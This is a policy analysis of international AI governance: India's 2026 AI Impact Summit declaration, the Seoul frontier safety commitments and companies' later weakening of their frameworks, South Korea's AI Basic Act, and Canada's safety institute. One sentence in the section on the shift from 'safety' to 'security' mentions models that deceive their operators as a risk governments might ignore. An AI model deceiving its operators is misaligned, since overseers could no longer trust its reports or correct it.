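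When a developer gathers evidence because EU law requires it and then copies some of it into a voluntary HAIP report, readers benefit because the report is public. But the law changed the developer's conduct, whereas defenders of convening expect the voluntary scheme to come first. The scheme would matter more in countries that have no such law, where customers and officials could use the published report.

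Some participants see a commercial benefit. Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce, which helped develop version 2.0, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that conflicting national rules are the main obstacle to responsible adoption and that companies need a common framework. Salesforce sells AI agents to businesses in many countries, so it would save money if governments accepted a single report, though no government has said it will.

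Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments in the Friends Group and large companies that deploy AI consider giving weight to good reports when they buy systems or choose partners. This would not need a treaty or American consent. Japan is well placed to go first because it started the process and its organisations have filed 17 of the 60 reports, more than any other country's. But a ministry that asked only for a report would get an unchecked document, so it would also have to ask which parts an independent auditor had examined and what the auditor had found.

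## India's 2026 AI Impact Summit and what its signatories agreed to

The summit India held in New Delhi in February 2026 was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in the Global South. India wanted far wider participation than the OECD's reporting scheme, which has drawn a few dozen organisations. Ninety countries have endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States and China, which had not both signed a summit text since Bletchley. But the declaration does not warn of the dangers that led Britain to call the first summit.

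### Why India chose "impact"

India opened its 2026 summit to the public, whereas Britain's was a closed meeting about the risks of frontier AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000 and calls the event more of a trade show than a policy conference. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, counts more than 500,000 people, including over 20 heads of state and 60 ministers. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, described the public access as a deliberate effort to democratise the summit.

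The word "impact" suited that effort. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a preview by the Indian think tank IDSA, presented the summit series as moving from aspiration towards implementation, and India's version as focused on inclusion. India also has practical reasons to prefer other subjects to safety. It has no frontier developer, so a summit on the risks of the most advanced models would have been mostly about other countries' companies, and India expects to gain mainly by using AI. *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance on Technology Cutoff* (Patel, 2026) reports that Krishnan made this argument in June, saying that the benefits come from "diffusion and deployment" in farming, health care, manufacturing and other sectors.

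Putting access first may also make sense even if the final aim is safety. A government whose citizens cannot afford AI, or whose languages the models handle badly, has little reason to send a minister to discuss loss of control over a frontier model. If it suspects that safety rules would keep the technology in rich countries, it has a reason to stay away. A host that offers help with access can get that government to attend, and may be able to raise the risks later.

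Language was one reason the offer was attractive. Casovan (2026) writes in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that fewer than 20% of the world's people identify as English speakers, yet developers have done most of their work in English. Language came up in almost every session she attended, and the Indian government announced eight home-grown models for the country's 22 recognised languages. In NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute said it was good for the world that people should not see AI only as a race between the United States and China, and that India was the country rejecting that view most confidently.

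American officials used a version of the access argument for their own purposes. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, claimed that a focus on safety and speculative risks "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy", then invited those countries to buy American AI. But the restrictions that have limited other countries' access came from the US government, not from a safety summit. Kratsios criticised the Biden administration's export rules for putting India in a second tier of customers, and four months after his speech the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its newest models.

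### The declaration's seven pillars

India organised the declaration around seven themes, which it called Chakras. Under each theme, the signatories describe a benefit they hope for and refer to one or more voluntary initiatives (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

| Pillar | Initiative | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Affordable access to basic AI resources |
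| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Copying successful uses of AI from one region to another |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Pooling research capacity |
| Access for social empowerment | An unnamed exchange platform | Sharing lessons about adoption |
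| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | Preparing workers and officials |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | AI that uses less energy |

The signatories did not promise to join or pay for any of these initiatives. They "take note" of most of them, a phrase that at the United Nations expresses neither approval nor disapproval. They "recognize the development of" the Trusted AI Commons, which is slightly more supportive. Their strongest wording is on energy, where they recognize that the guiding principles "would guide us" towards efficient systems.

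### From catastrophic harm to "security aspects"

The third pillar is the only one that deals with the dangers of AI. In it, the signatories agreed that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and to gaining the technology's benefits. They noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognised the importance of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation" while promoting the public interest.

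At Bletchley, governments had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular worries, described the problem of keeping such systems under human control, and put a strong responsibility for safety on the companies that build them. The New Delhi text contains none of this. The words "safety", "risk", "harm" and "frontier" do not appear in it, and neither does any reference to the earlier summits, the safety institutes or the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio presented in New Delhi that week.

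The switch from "safety" to "security" changes the meaning as well as the tone. Security usually means protecting a system from attackers, while safety also covers harm a system causes without being attacked. A reader could stretch "security aspects" to include models that deceive their operators, but a government could ignore such models without breaking its commitment.

The signatories' stated reason for wanting trustworthy AI also changed, from preventing harm at Bletchley to getting people to trust AI enough to use it in New Delhi. These aims often require the same work, since a hospital will not buy a diagnostic tool that makes frequent mistakes. They require different work when a danger is rare or hard for the customer to see. For example, a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not deter a hospital from using it to write discharge letters.

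### Ninety countries

The number of endorsements kept rising after the summit. On 21 February it stood at 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Three days later, The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, although the 91 in its headline includes the two organisations. The undated official list now has 90 countries, the European Union and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development.

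Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Turkey also endorsed the New Delhi text. Its other 64 signatories are new since Bletchley and include Russia, Iran, Cuba, Ethiopia, Nepal and Bolivia. The number of African signatories rose from three to 12. This wider participation is a gain for anyone who thinks AI safety will eventually need nearly every government, because officials in dozens of capitals now have some connection with the summit series.

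A draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, already has the final text's passage on security, word for word. The draft has only the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsing countries' names. Governments therefore did not remove the warnings during bargaining in New Delhi, which makes it harder to show that the larger membership led to the loss of safety content, as sceptics had predicted. India may have written a text from the start that almost anyone could accept, or it may have removed stronger language in an earlier round, since the draft is labelled "revised".

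India may also have left safety out of the New Delhi text because it wanted American support above all. The Paris statement, which had about two-thirds as many signatories, praised the two safety summits, but the United States refused to sign it. Wanting American support would have been a reason to omit safety however many smaller countries came. The New Delhi text is therefore consistent with the view that wide membership weakens a declaration, but it isn't enough to distinguish the effect of 64 extra countries from the effect of the United States.

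The 26 governments that signed both texts have not withdrawn their warning at Bletchley that AI could cause a catastrophe, and diplomats can still quote it to them. But the governments have become less consistent about repeating it. A new minister who read only the latest declaration would not learn that governments had ever agreed to such a warning.

### Why the United States signed

Kratsios did not mention the declaration in his speech. He repeated that the United States rejects global governance of AI and warned other governments against joining "purely symbolic" efforts. Brookings infers that Washington may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, though it opposes international rules and new governing bodies.

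A comparison with Paris only partly supports this inference, since the Paris text was not binding either. The wording changed more than the legal force. American officials reportedly objected in 2025 to language on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. The Paris statement had "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title, and neither word is in the New Delhi text. The signatories discuss energy mostly in terms of efficiency and cost. They still call for international cooperation, but now "while respecting national sovereignty". The declaration includes the summit's three guiding themes, or Sutras, but not their names, one of which is "Planet", according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

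Britain's change of position is more puzzling, because it had criticized the Paris text on global governance and national security, and the New Delhi text is no stronger on either. Perhaps Britain found it easier to decline to sign in Paris because the United States also declined, though Britain denied following Washington.

The United States also had trade and diplomatic reasons to please India, which joined the US-led Pax Silica the same week. Fortune (2026) described this as a significant improvement in relations after friction over India's purchases of Russian oil. The Americans had nothing to lose by signing India's declaration, and a refusal would have spoiled the occasion.

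### The separate statement with India

India and the United States also issued a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* describes as an addendum to the Pax Silica declaration. It was much blunter than the text the other governments endorsed. In the text printed by Kerala Kaumudi, the two countries wanted to leave behind a "paralysis of fear" and embrace what AI could offer. They believed a significant risk facing the free world was "not the advancement of AI, but the failure to lead it". According to NDTV, they planned to promote pro-growth regulation, cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and make it easier for private money and advanced processors to cross borders.

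In one week, India endorsed a text with China and Russia about sharing AI with all humanity, and another with the United States about the free world's need to lead. Many governments hedge like this, and India has done it for decades in other fields. Although China endorsed the declaration, a Chinese official could fairly ask whether India had already chosen a side, which complicates India's position as a host that neither China nor the United States has reason to fear.

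The American text was then diluted too. In June, the US official in charge of Pax Silica announced that 35 nations had signed a multi-country version. *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps the support for growth-friendly regulation but omits the phrases "paralysis of fear" and "failure to lead". It also replaces "free enterprise" with "innovation, and fair competition" and adds workers, citizens and communities to the people who should benefit. Many of the 35 governments have their own safety or competition laws, so they may have wanted a softer text. Adding signatories seems to soften expressions of enthusiasm for AI as well as warnings about it.

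At the same June meeting, Indian officials raised a more urgent concern, which was whether the United States could suddenly cut off AI systems that India had come to rely on. The Americans had just cut off Anthropic's foreign customers. Krishnan understood that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and told a reporter, "I think that was an assurance." Patel reports no written guarantee. Four months after India made access the centre of its summit, its own access still depended on a spoken promise from the United States.

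### What became of the initiatives

The summit's charter, sets of principles, guidance note and two playbooks are documents that can be useful without further meetings. The two Commons, the science network and the exchange platform need continuous work. For example, someone has to decide which tools belong in the Trusted AI Commons and remove benchmarks that new models have made too easy. Brookings reports that participants in New Delhi discussed how models keep reaching the top of existing tests.

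The signatories assigned none of that work, and their declaration includes no host institution, budget, membership list or deadline for any of the seven pillars, so it lacks what an outsider would need to check progress. A ministry or university may have supplied some of these details later, which the declaration would not show. When the Swiss government, the next host, announced its priorities for 2027 in August 2026, it mentioned none of the Indian initiatives, but this is only limited evidence about whether anyone followed up on them.

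American programmes announced at the same summit had clearer owners than the Commons, so a health minister seeking help in March 2026 would have found it easier to learn whom to contact about them. Kratsios named four US agencies and a new World Bank fund that had started schemes to help developing countries pay for American AI. A new corps of technical volunteers within the Peace Corps, the US government's overseas volunteer service, would help them install it. According to Brookings, the US standards agency NIST was given responsibility for an initiative on standards for AI agents. These programmes promote exports, and most have little to do with safety.

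Indian firms and leading foreign developers endorsed a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced. Among other things, the companies agreed to analyse and publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their AI systems, so that policymakers and researchers can understand AI's effects. Fortune calls these promises safety commitments, although the usage data would mostly help governments track changes in jobs and skills.

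This commitment is at least easy to check, because a company either publishes the data or does not. Publication is weaker evidence that the summit changed a company's behaviour, since some companies had already published similar work. Anthropic had been publishing reports of this kind since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of how people use ChatGPT that September. Companies that had published nothing before, especially the Indian ones, are more informative cases. The commitment is also milder than those made in Seoul, where developers promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to release a model if they could not keep the risk below them.

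### Criticism from both sides

Civil society groups had anticipated the change. A month before the summit, *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) said that the original vision of a safety summit had "diluted over time". It described each meeting as a struggle between the host's ambitions, the realities of power and the AI industry, and called for a "people-centered alternative". This complaint differs from that of researchers who worry about catastrophe, because a ban on dangerous models could still leave a few companies in control of the rest. But both groups would find little in the declaration that places duties on companies.

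Kratsios also saw a move from safety to action to impact, but he welcomed it. He suspected that the changes were mostly "cosmetic" and complained that too many international forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

India's technology ministry called the declaration a significant milestone in global cooperation. Open admission also brought in people whom earlier hosts had left out. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* reports that one project paid for about four dozen academics and campaigners, mostly from developing countries, to travel to New Delhi, where it ran two days of sessions on topics including safety frameworks and the capacity to test AI. Casovan found more emphasis on cooperation and shared tools than she had expected, and thought it "almost seemed like a shift back" to the discussions at Bletchley.

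Her account is one visitor's impression, but it suggests that people in New Delhi discussed safety more than the declaration indicates. That gives some support to defenders of convening, who value contact between experts more than the wording of communiqués. It also means that the safety work took place mainly in side events. Their organisers have to find new money and a new venue each time, and no government has to respond to their conclusions.

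### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). When President Guy Parmelin announced the plan in New Delhi, he urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that he wanted the summit to focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules. He also named the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028 and said the two countries would work together on the Geneva summit. Earlier hosts have changed the series' direction almost every year, and overlapping preparations might make such changes less likely.

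The official plan is broader than Parmelin's first description. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The plan has two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", and does not mention international law. The word "safe" has returned, but it refers to how people use AI rather than how companies build it.

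Switzerland's department for the environment, transport, energy and communications is leading the preparations, and Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, will coordinate them. CERN is a fitting background for the job because its member states have for decades shared the cost of machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Gianotti will have much less money to work with. The government estimates the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. It wants partnerships that last beyond the summit but has not announced any money for them. It will accept sponsors but says they will have no influence over the agenda.

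The Geneva summit can also no longer distinguish itself by how many countries attend, because the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held there in July 2026, drew people from more than 170. A summit that aimed only to exceed India's 90 endorsements would duplicate the UN's work. With a smaller group, Switzerland could try to restore what the New Delhi text lacks, starting with a plain statement of which AI capabilities governments consider dangerous. It would then have to decide whether to go ahead if the United States refused to sign.

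## South Korea and Canada as hosts, lawmakers and partners

South Korea co-chaired the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and Canada led the G7 in 2025, so both have had time to act on what they asked of others. South Korea passed a law that puts duties on the developers of the largest models, while Canada let its main AI bill lapse and now relies on a safety institute, narrower laws and agreements with other governments. Companies also made promises with a deadline at the Seoul summit, and researchers have since checked which companies kept them.

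### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the South Korean and British governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first sixteen companies to sign included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai, and South Korea's Naver and Samsung. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would explain how the company would manage severe risks from its most capable models. AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

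Each company had to set thresholds in its framework at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. It also had to explain how it chose them, give specific examples and describe what it would do if a model reached one. For example, a developer might decide that no model should be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It would then have to test new models for that ability and add safeguards to any that had it. If no safeguard brought the risk below the threshold, the company had promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

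The commitments also let the companies change their approach as the science developed, provided they publicly explained the changes and their reasons. The companies had to consult their home governments on thresholds only "as appropriate", and they could keep commercially sensitive details private. The commitments are voluntary, so no government could punish a company for breaking them, and nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them.

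### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

The deadline passed when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' promises, reported that most signatories had not fully kept theirs. Its press release, which appears in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), names Mistral, Meta and xAI among those that fell short.

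Some companies published late, and four more joined the commitments, bringing the total to twenty. By the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from twelve companies. Ten were original signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI), and two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. Six companies had published nothing that METR counted, including Mistral, which is based in France, the host of the summit at which the frameworks were due. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

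Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, DeepMind by only a few days, so the commitments cannot explain those three. The frameworks of the other nine companies on METR's list came afterwards. All twelve companies had signed the commitments, while DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer that had not signed, is not on the list. This is only weak evidence of the summit's effect, because companies willing to write a framework were probably also more willing to sign.

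The companies still did better than the Seoul ministers, whose joint plan on risk thresholds lapsed at the same deadline. The companies may have done better because each was responsible for its own document.

### How researchers graded the frameworks

Publishing a framework is much easier than writing one that limits what a company can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Canada's Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better using existing practices.

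Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The Seoul commitments specified that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, but many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The standard is demanding for a young industry. Stelling and colleagues also graded only what companies had written down, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework requires.

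The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than frameworks. The July 2026 edition gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, while Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached a danger threshold.

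The institute campaigns on catastrophic risk and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so another panel might have given higher grades. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, and argued that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on the safety decisions that a few firms make in secret. But the finding about pauses, which concerns the most demanding promise in the Seoul commitments, depends much less on the reviewers' views because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

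### What changed when companies revised them

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the fullest record of these changes, tracing individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments.

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example, originally referred to "substantially accelerating" progress, such as doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The revised version keeps the phrase but drops the number and the dates, which makes it harder for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed it. In its announcement, DeepMind said it had sharpened its capability levels.

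Zhu also checked whether readers could learn about each change from the company's own account of the revision. For 64% of changes, the account did not identify both the commitment and the direction of the change. For 30%, it did not even mention that type of commitment in general terms. Companies were more open about improvements. By the stricter standard, they failed to identify 52% of strengthened commitments, compared with 70% of weakened ones. Anthropic published marked-up copies of most of its revisions but not of the largest, which made 86 significant changes. xAI published no account of any of the revisions studied.

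The signatories had promised to explain changes to their approach and give reasons for them. A company could keep that promise with a general explanation, even if readers had to find most of the changes themselves, but it is hard to see how xAI's silence kept it. The numbers warrant caution because language models did the first coding and the reliability checks, and only Zhu coded the changes by hand. A weaker commitment is also not always a mistake, since a company may drop a test that turned out to be useless.

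Zhu still counted only twelve developers with frameworks in September 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit. The promise to publish therefore visibly affected some companies, but the eight that had not kept it by late 2025 apparently felt no pressure to catch up.

### What South Korea's AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes three sets of duties. Companies must be open about their use of generative AI. Operators of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI used in critical sectors, must plan how to protect users and must let people supervise the system. The third set, safety duties for "high-performance" AI, is closest to what governments discussed in Seoul.

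According to Schwab and colleagues, South Korea counts a system as high-performance only if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, is at the state of the art, and poses a sufficiently severe risk. The EU's computing threshold is ten times lower, and a model above it is presumed to carry systemic risk unless the company can show otherwise. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but fall outside South Korea's category.

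The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* locates the duties for high-performance systems in Article 32 of the law. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), companies must have a plan for managing risks and measures to protect users throughout the system's life, and must report on how they have carried these out. Under the law there are a government decree, ministry notices on how to comply, and guidelines with checklists and forms. The guidelines are not binding, but another law firm, Baker Botts, says the ministry intends them to shape how companies apply the rules.

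Unlike the Seoul ministers' statement, the Act names no catastrophic dangers. Schwab and colleagues find that it refers instead to infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. Their summary lists the EU as the only jurisdiction in the sample that compels developers to test their models, but their detailed findings also count Article 30 of the Korean Act. That article covers verification and certification, so it imposes at best a weaker duty than an order to run particular tests.

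### A law with a delayed start

The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for enforcement but will generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters. The ministry makes exceptions for serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Officials have said they may extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions.

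Even after that, the fines will be light. The ministry will first order a company to correct a problem, and can fine it only if it doesn't comply. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), a negligible sum for any frontier developer. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service, which could cost far more.

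Critics have attacked the law from opposite directions. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, objects to its broad definitions, compute threshold and paperwork, and would rather have the government judge how systems perform. An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the government used the decree to delay the law's consequences and narrow its reach. The ministry's own documents described the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Both criticisms can be right, since companies may have to file a lot of paperwork that the regulator never acts on.

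South Korea's requirement that foreign companies have a local representative may prove more useful than the fines. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported the requirement in September 2025, when the ministry set out its plans for the decree. A middle power cannot license a developer in California, but South Korea can require the developer to have someone in Seoul who responds to the ministry.

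Neither the Act nor the decree sets up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Under voluntary guidelines, South Korean financial companies should immediately tell their supervisor about an incident that could spread through the financial system, but the guidelines do not cover model developers. A notice for high-performance systems, on which the ministry was consulting in mid-2026, may fill part of this gap.

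### South Korea at APEC and the United Nations

South Korea continued to convene after 2024, with results more like those of the New Delhi summit than the Seoul summit. In 2025 it chaired APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies that includes the United States and China. At Gyeongju on 1 November, the leaders adopted an AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030. The United States and China both accepted it, three and a half months before they endorsed India's declaration. The initiative is mostly about innovation, skills, infrastructure and wider access, with only general language on trust and security. APEC's texts are not binding, and it decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked stronger wording.

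Five weeks earlier, President Lee Jae-myung had chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI and international peace. Yoshua Bengio was among the speakers, so governments that can adopt binding resolutions heard evidence on severe risks, but the Council adopted nothing. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected global governance of AI, as he would again in New Delhi. South Korea could choose the subject because it held the Council's monthly presidency, but the presidency gave it no power over the permanent members' vetoes.

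South Korea's work on military AI has lasted longer. It co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain with the Netherlands in The Hague in 2023, then held the second in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, supported the Seoul summit's non-binding "Blueprint for Action". The series continued under a new host when Spain held the third summit in February 2026, but only 35 of the roughly 85 countries present endorsed that summit's text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

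### Canada's G7 presidency and its safety institute

Canada hosted the G7 in 2025 and mostly used the opportunity to promote AI adoption rather than safety. At Kananaskis in June, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity", in which they encouraged governments and small businesses to adopt AI faster and discussed AI's demand for energy. They called for AI to be secure, responsible and trustworthy, but added no new duties or checks for frontier developers. Canada's new AI minister, Evan Solomon, had signalled the same change at home, saying the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

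Canada's main AI safety body, the AI Safety Institute, predates that government. Canada launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It supports university research and government projects, and has taken part in joint tests with institutes abroad. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that one body runs the academic programmes and another runs the research that government directs. The National Research Council had only recently begun to advertise for staff to evaluate frontier models. So although the institute does well on staff and money, one sign of lasting coordination, its capacity to examine the most advanced models was still small in mid-2026.

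In its strategy published that June, the Canadian government committed to expanding the institute. Schwab and colleagues say it was renamed the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, but the Canadian and British governments still used the old name in October. The institute cannot make a developer hand over a model or act on test results.

### From a failed bill to "AI for All"

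Canada tried to regulate AI earlier than South Korea. In 2022 its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have put duties on "high-impact" systems but left the definition of such systems to later regulations. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and in late 2023 the government proposed amendments to extend the bill to general-purpose models. Critics found the bill vague and complained that the government had not consulted the public while drafting it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The bill died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session.

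The three tracks of Canadian AI policy are national capacity, legislation against specific harms, and the issue-based coalitions of Carney's doctrine. Ottawa has not tried to revive an AI law covering the whole economy. Its "AI for All" strategy of June 2026 contributes most to national capacity. The strategy aims to protect Canadians from harm, spread the use of AI, build infrastructure under Canadian control and help domestic companies grow.

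Critics cited by the Council on Foreign Relations object that the strategy is largely voluntary and that nobody is responsible for coordinating national security across its six parts. They also question some of its reasoning, such as the assumption that people will trust AI more as they learn more about it. Better-informed people might reasonably trust some systems less.

Funding is another difficulty. Canada's safety institute has C$50 million, one-fortieth of the C$2 billion the government has committed to its programme for national computing power. Meta plans to invest C$13 billion in one Albertan data centre. Canada can probably afford to test models made by others, but the strategy does not oblige developers to submit them. Canada also has a voluntary code for generative AI, but Schwab and colleagues' expert gave it little weight because the major frontier developers had not signed it.

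### The renewed partnership with Britain

Canada has been more active abroad since the summer of 2026. On 18 September Solomon called a meeting of like-minded ministers on AI safety, and three days later Carney signed the Call for Control. Canada later signed the Paris Call. On 13 October, while Solomon was visiting London, Canada and Britain renewed an AI safety partnership they had announced in May 2024.

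Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- developing compatible security standards that both countries can recognise
- sharing more information, with sensitive reports going through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand
- regular exchanges between technical staff on AI capabilities, risks and methods of evaluation

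The two institutes will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. That could help Canada quickly, because Britain's institute has examined frontier models for longer and a Canadian official who spent six months there could bring back its methods.

The partnership has outlasted changes of prime minister in both countries, which suggests that it does not depend on one leader's enthusiasm. But Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), which has almost the same text, also contains no budget, timetable or staff numbers. "Exploring" an exchange commits neither side to sending anyone. The partnership is also only partly an alternative to Washington, since the most sensitive information would travel through the Five Eyes, an alliance that includes the United States. This may be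 sensible for cyberattacks, where American agencies know a great deal, but it would be less comfortable if the information concerned a dispute over access to an American company's model.

### How typical the two countries are

South Korea is unusual among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, while Canada looks much more like the rest.

| | South Korea | Canada | All twenty jurisdictions |
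|---|---|---|---|
| Binding provisions on general-purpose AI | Eight | Fewer than eight | Ten jurisdictions have none |
| Legal threshold based on the model itself | 10²⁶ operations, with two other conditions | None | Only the EU and South Korea have one |
| Body that evaluates models | Yes, without power to enforce | Yes, without power to enforce | Eleven have one; only the EU's can enforce |
| Duty to report serious incidents | Voluntary guidance for financial companies | None | Ten have no duty of their own |

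In Canada, as in Britain and Japan, the government builds the capacity to evaluate models and companies cooperate by agreement. This "capacity first" approach is common. Across the sample, 46% of the provisions on assessing systemic risk assign the work to a public authority rather than a company. Canada has the institution needed for an incident-reporting duty but has not created the duty. The Canadian expert did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is to commercialise the technology.

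South Korea is the only jurisdiction outside the EU that has, on its own initiative, passed a law that defines these models, sets a threshold and imposes duties on providers. Japan and Singapore rely on guidance and voluntary tools, an approach that Schwab and colleagues judge to differ from South Korea's as much as either differs from the EU's. Demanding bills in Kenya and Nigeria, and similar ones in Brazil and Chile, had not become law by the end of July 2026.

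The comparison shows what governments have written better than it shows what they do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a country without binding law may still influence companies. South Korea, by contrast, has had binding duties for most of 2026, but its ministry was not enforcing them.

### Whether the summits caused the rules

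South Korea's parliament passed the Act seven months after the Seoul summit, but drafting had begun much earlier, so the timing does not show that hosting led the country to regulate. A parliamentary subcommittee approved a version of the bill in February 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and it lapsed when that parliament's term ended in May 2024. The new parliament took office nine days after the Seoul summit began and would have had to restart the work even without the summit.

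The politics of December 2024 also make it unlikely that the summit led directly to the AI Basic Act. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had hosted the summit, declared martial law on 3 December, and the National Assembly impeached him on the 14th. It passed the Act on the 26th, while he was suspended from office. The opposition held a majority, so the law was hardly Yoon's attempt to keep promises he had made at the summit. The summit may have made AI more prominent and the vote easier, but parliament had its own reasons to act.

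The Act's content also casts doubt on the idea that lawmakers set out to enforce the Seoul commitments. If they had, they would probably have required companies to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks and to explain any revisions. Instead, they chose a measure of computing power and a separate category for high-impact uses. Framework duties closer to the Seoul text became law elsewhere. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, within 30 days of a material change, a revised version with a justification. It can fine them up to US$1 million for breaking their own framework, about fifty times the Korean maximum. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice must give the AI Office a framework.

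These laws are the best evidence in this case for the argument that voluntary practice becomes law. Lawmakers can more easily require a document that a dozen developers have already written. The summit deserves some of the credit for the nine frameworks that followed it, but the first companies had developed the idea by themselves. California and the EU have the market power or jurisdiction to enforce it.

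Canada's record shows even less influence from summits on legislation. The government introduced its bill before the first AI summit, and the bill failed to pass even though Canada attended two summits. Domestic concerns about vagueness, innovation and later dependence on American technology better explain the government's changes of course. *Middle Powers in Global AI Governance* (2026), a comparison of Britain and South Korea, similarly attributes those two hosts' different approaches to domestic preferences and to how each hedges between the great powers.

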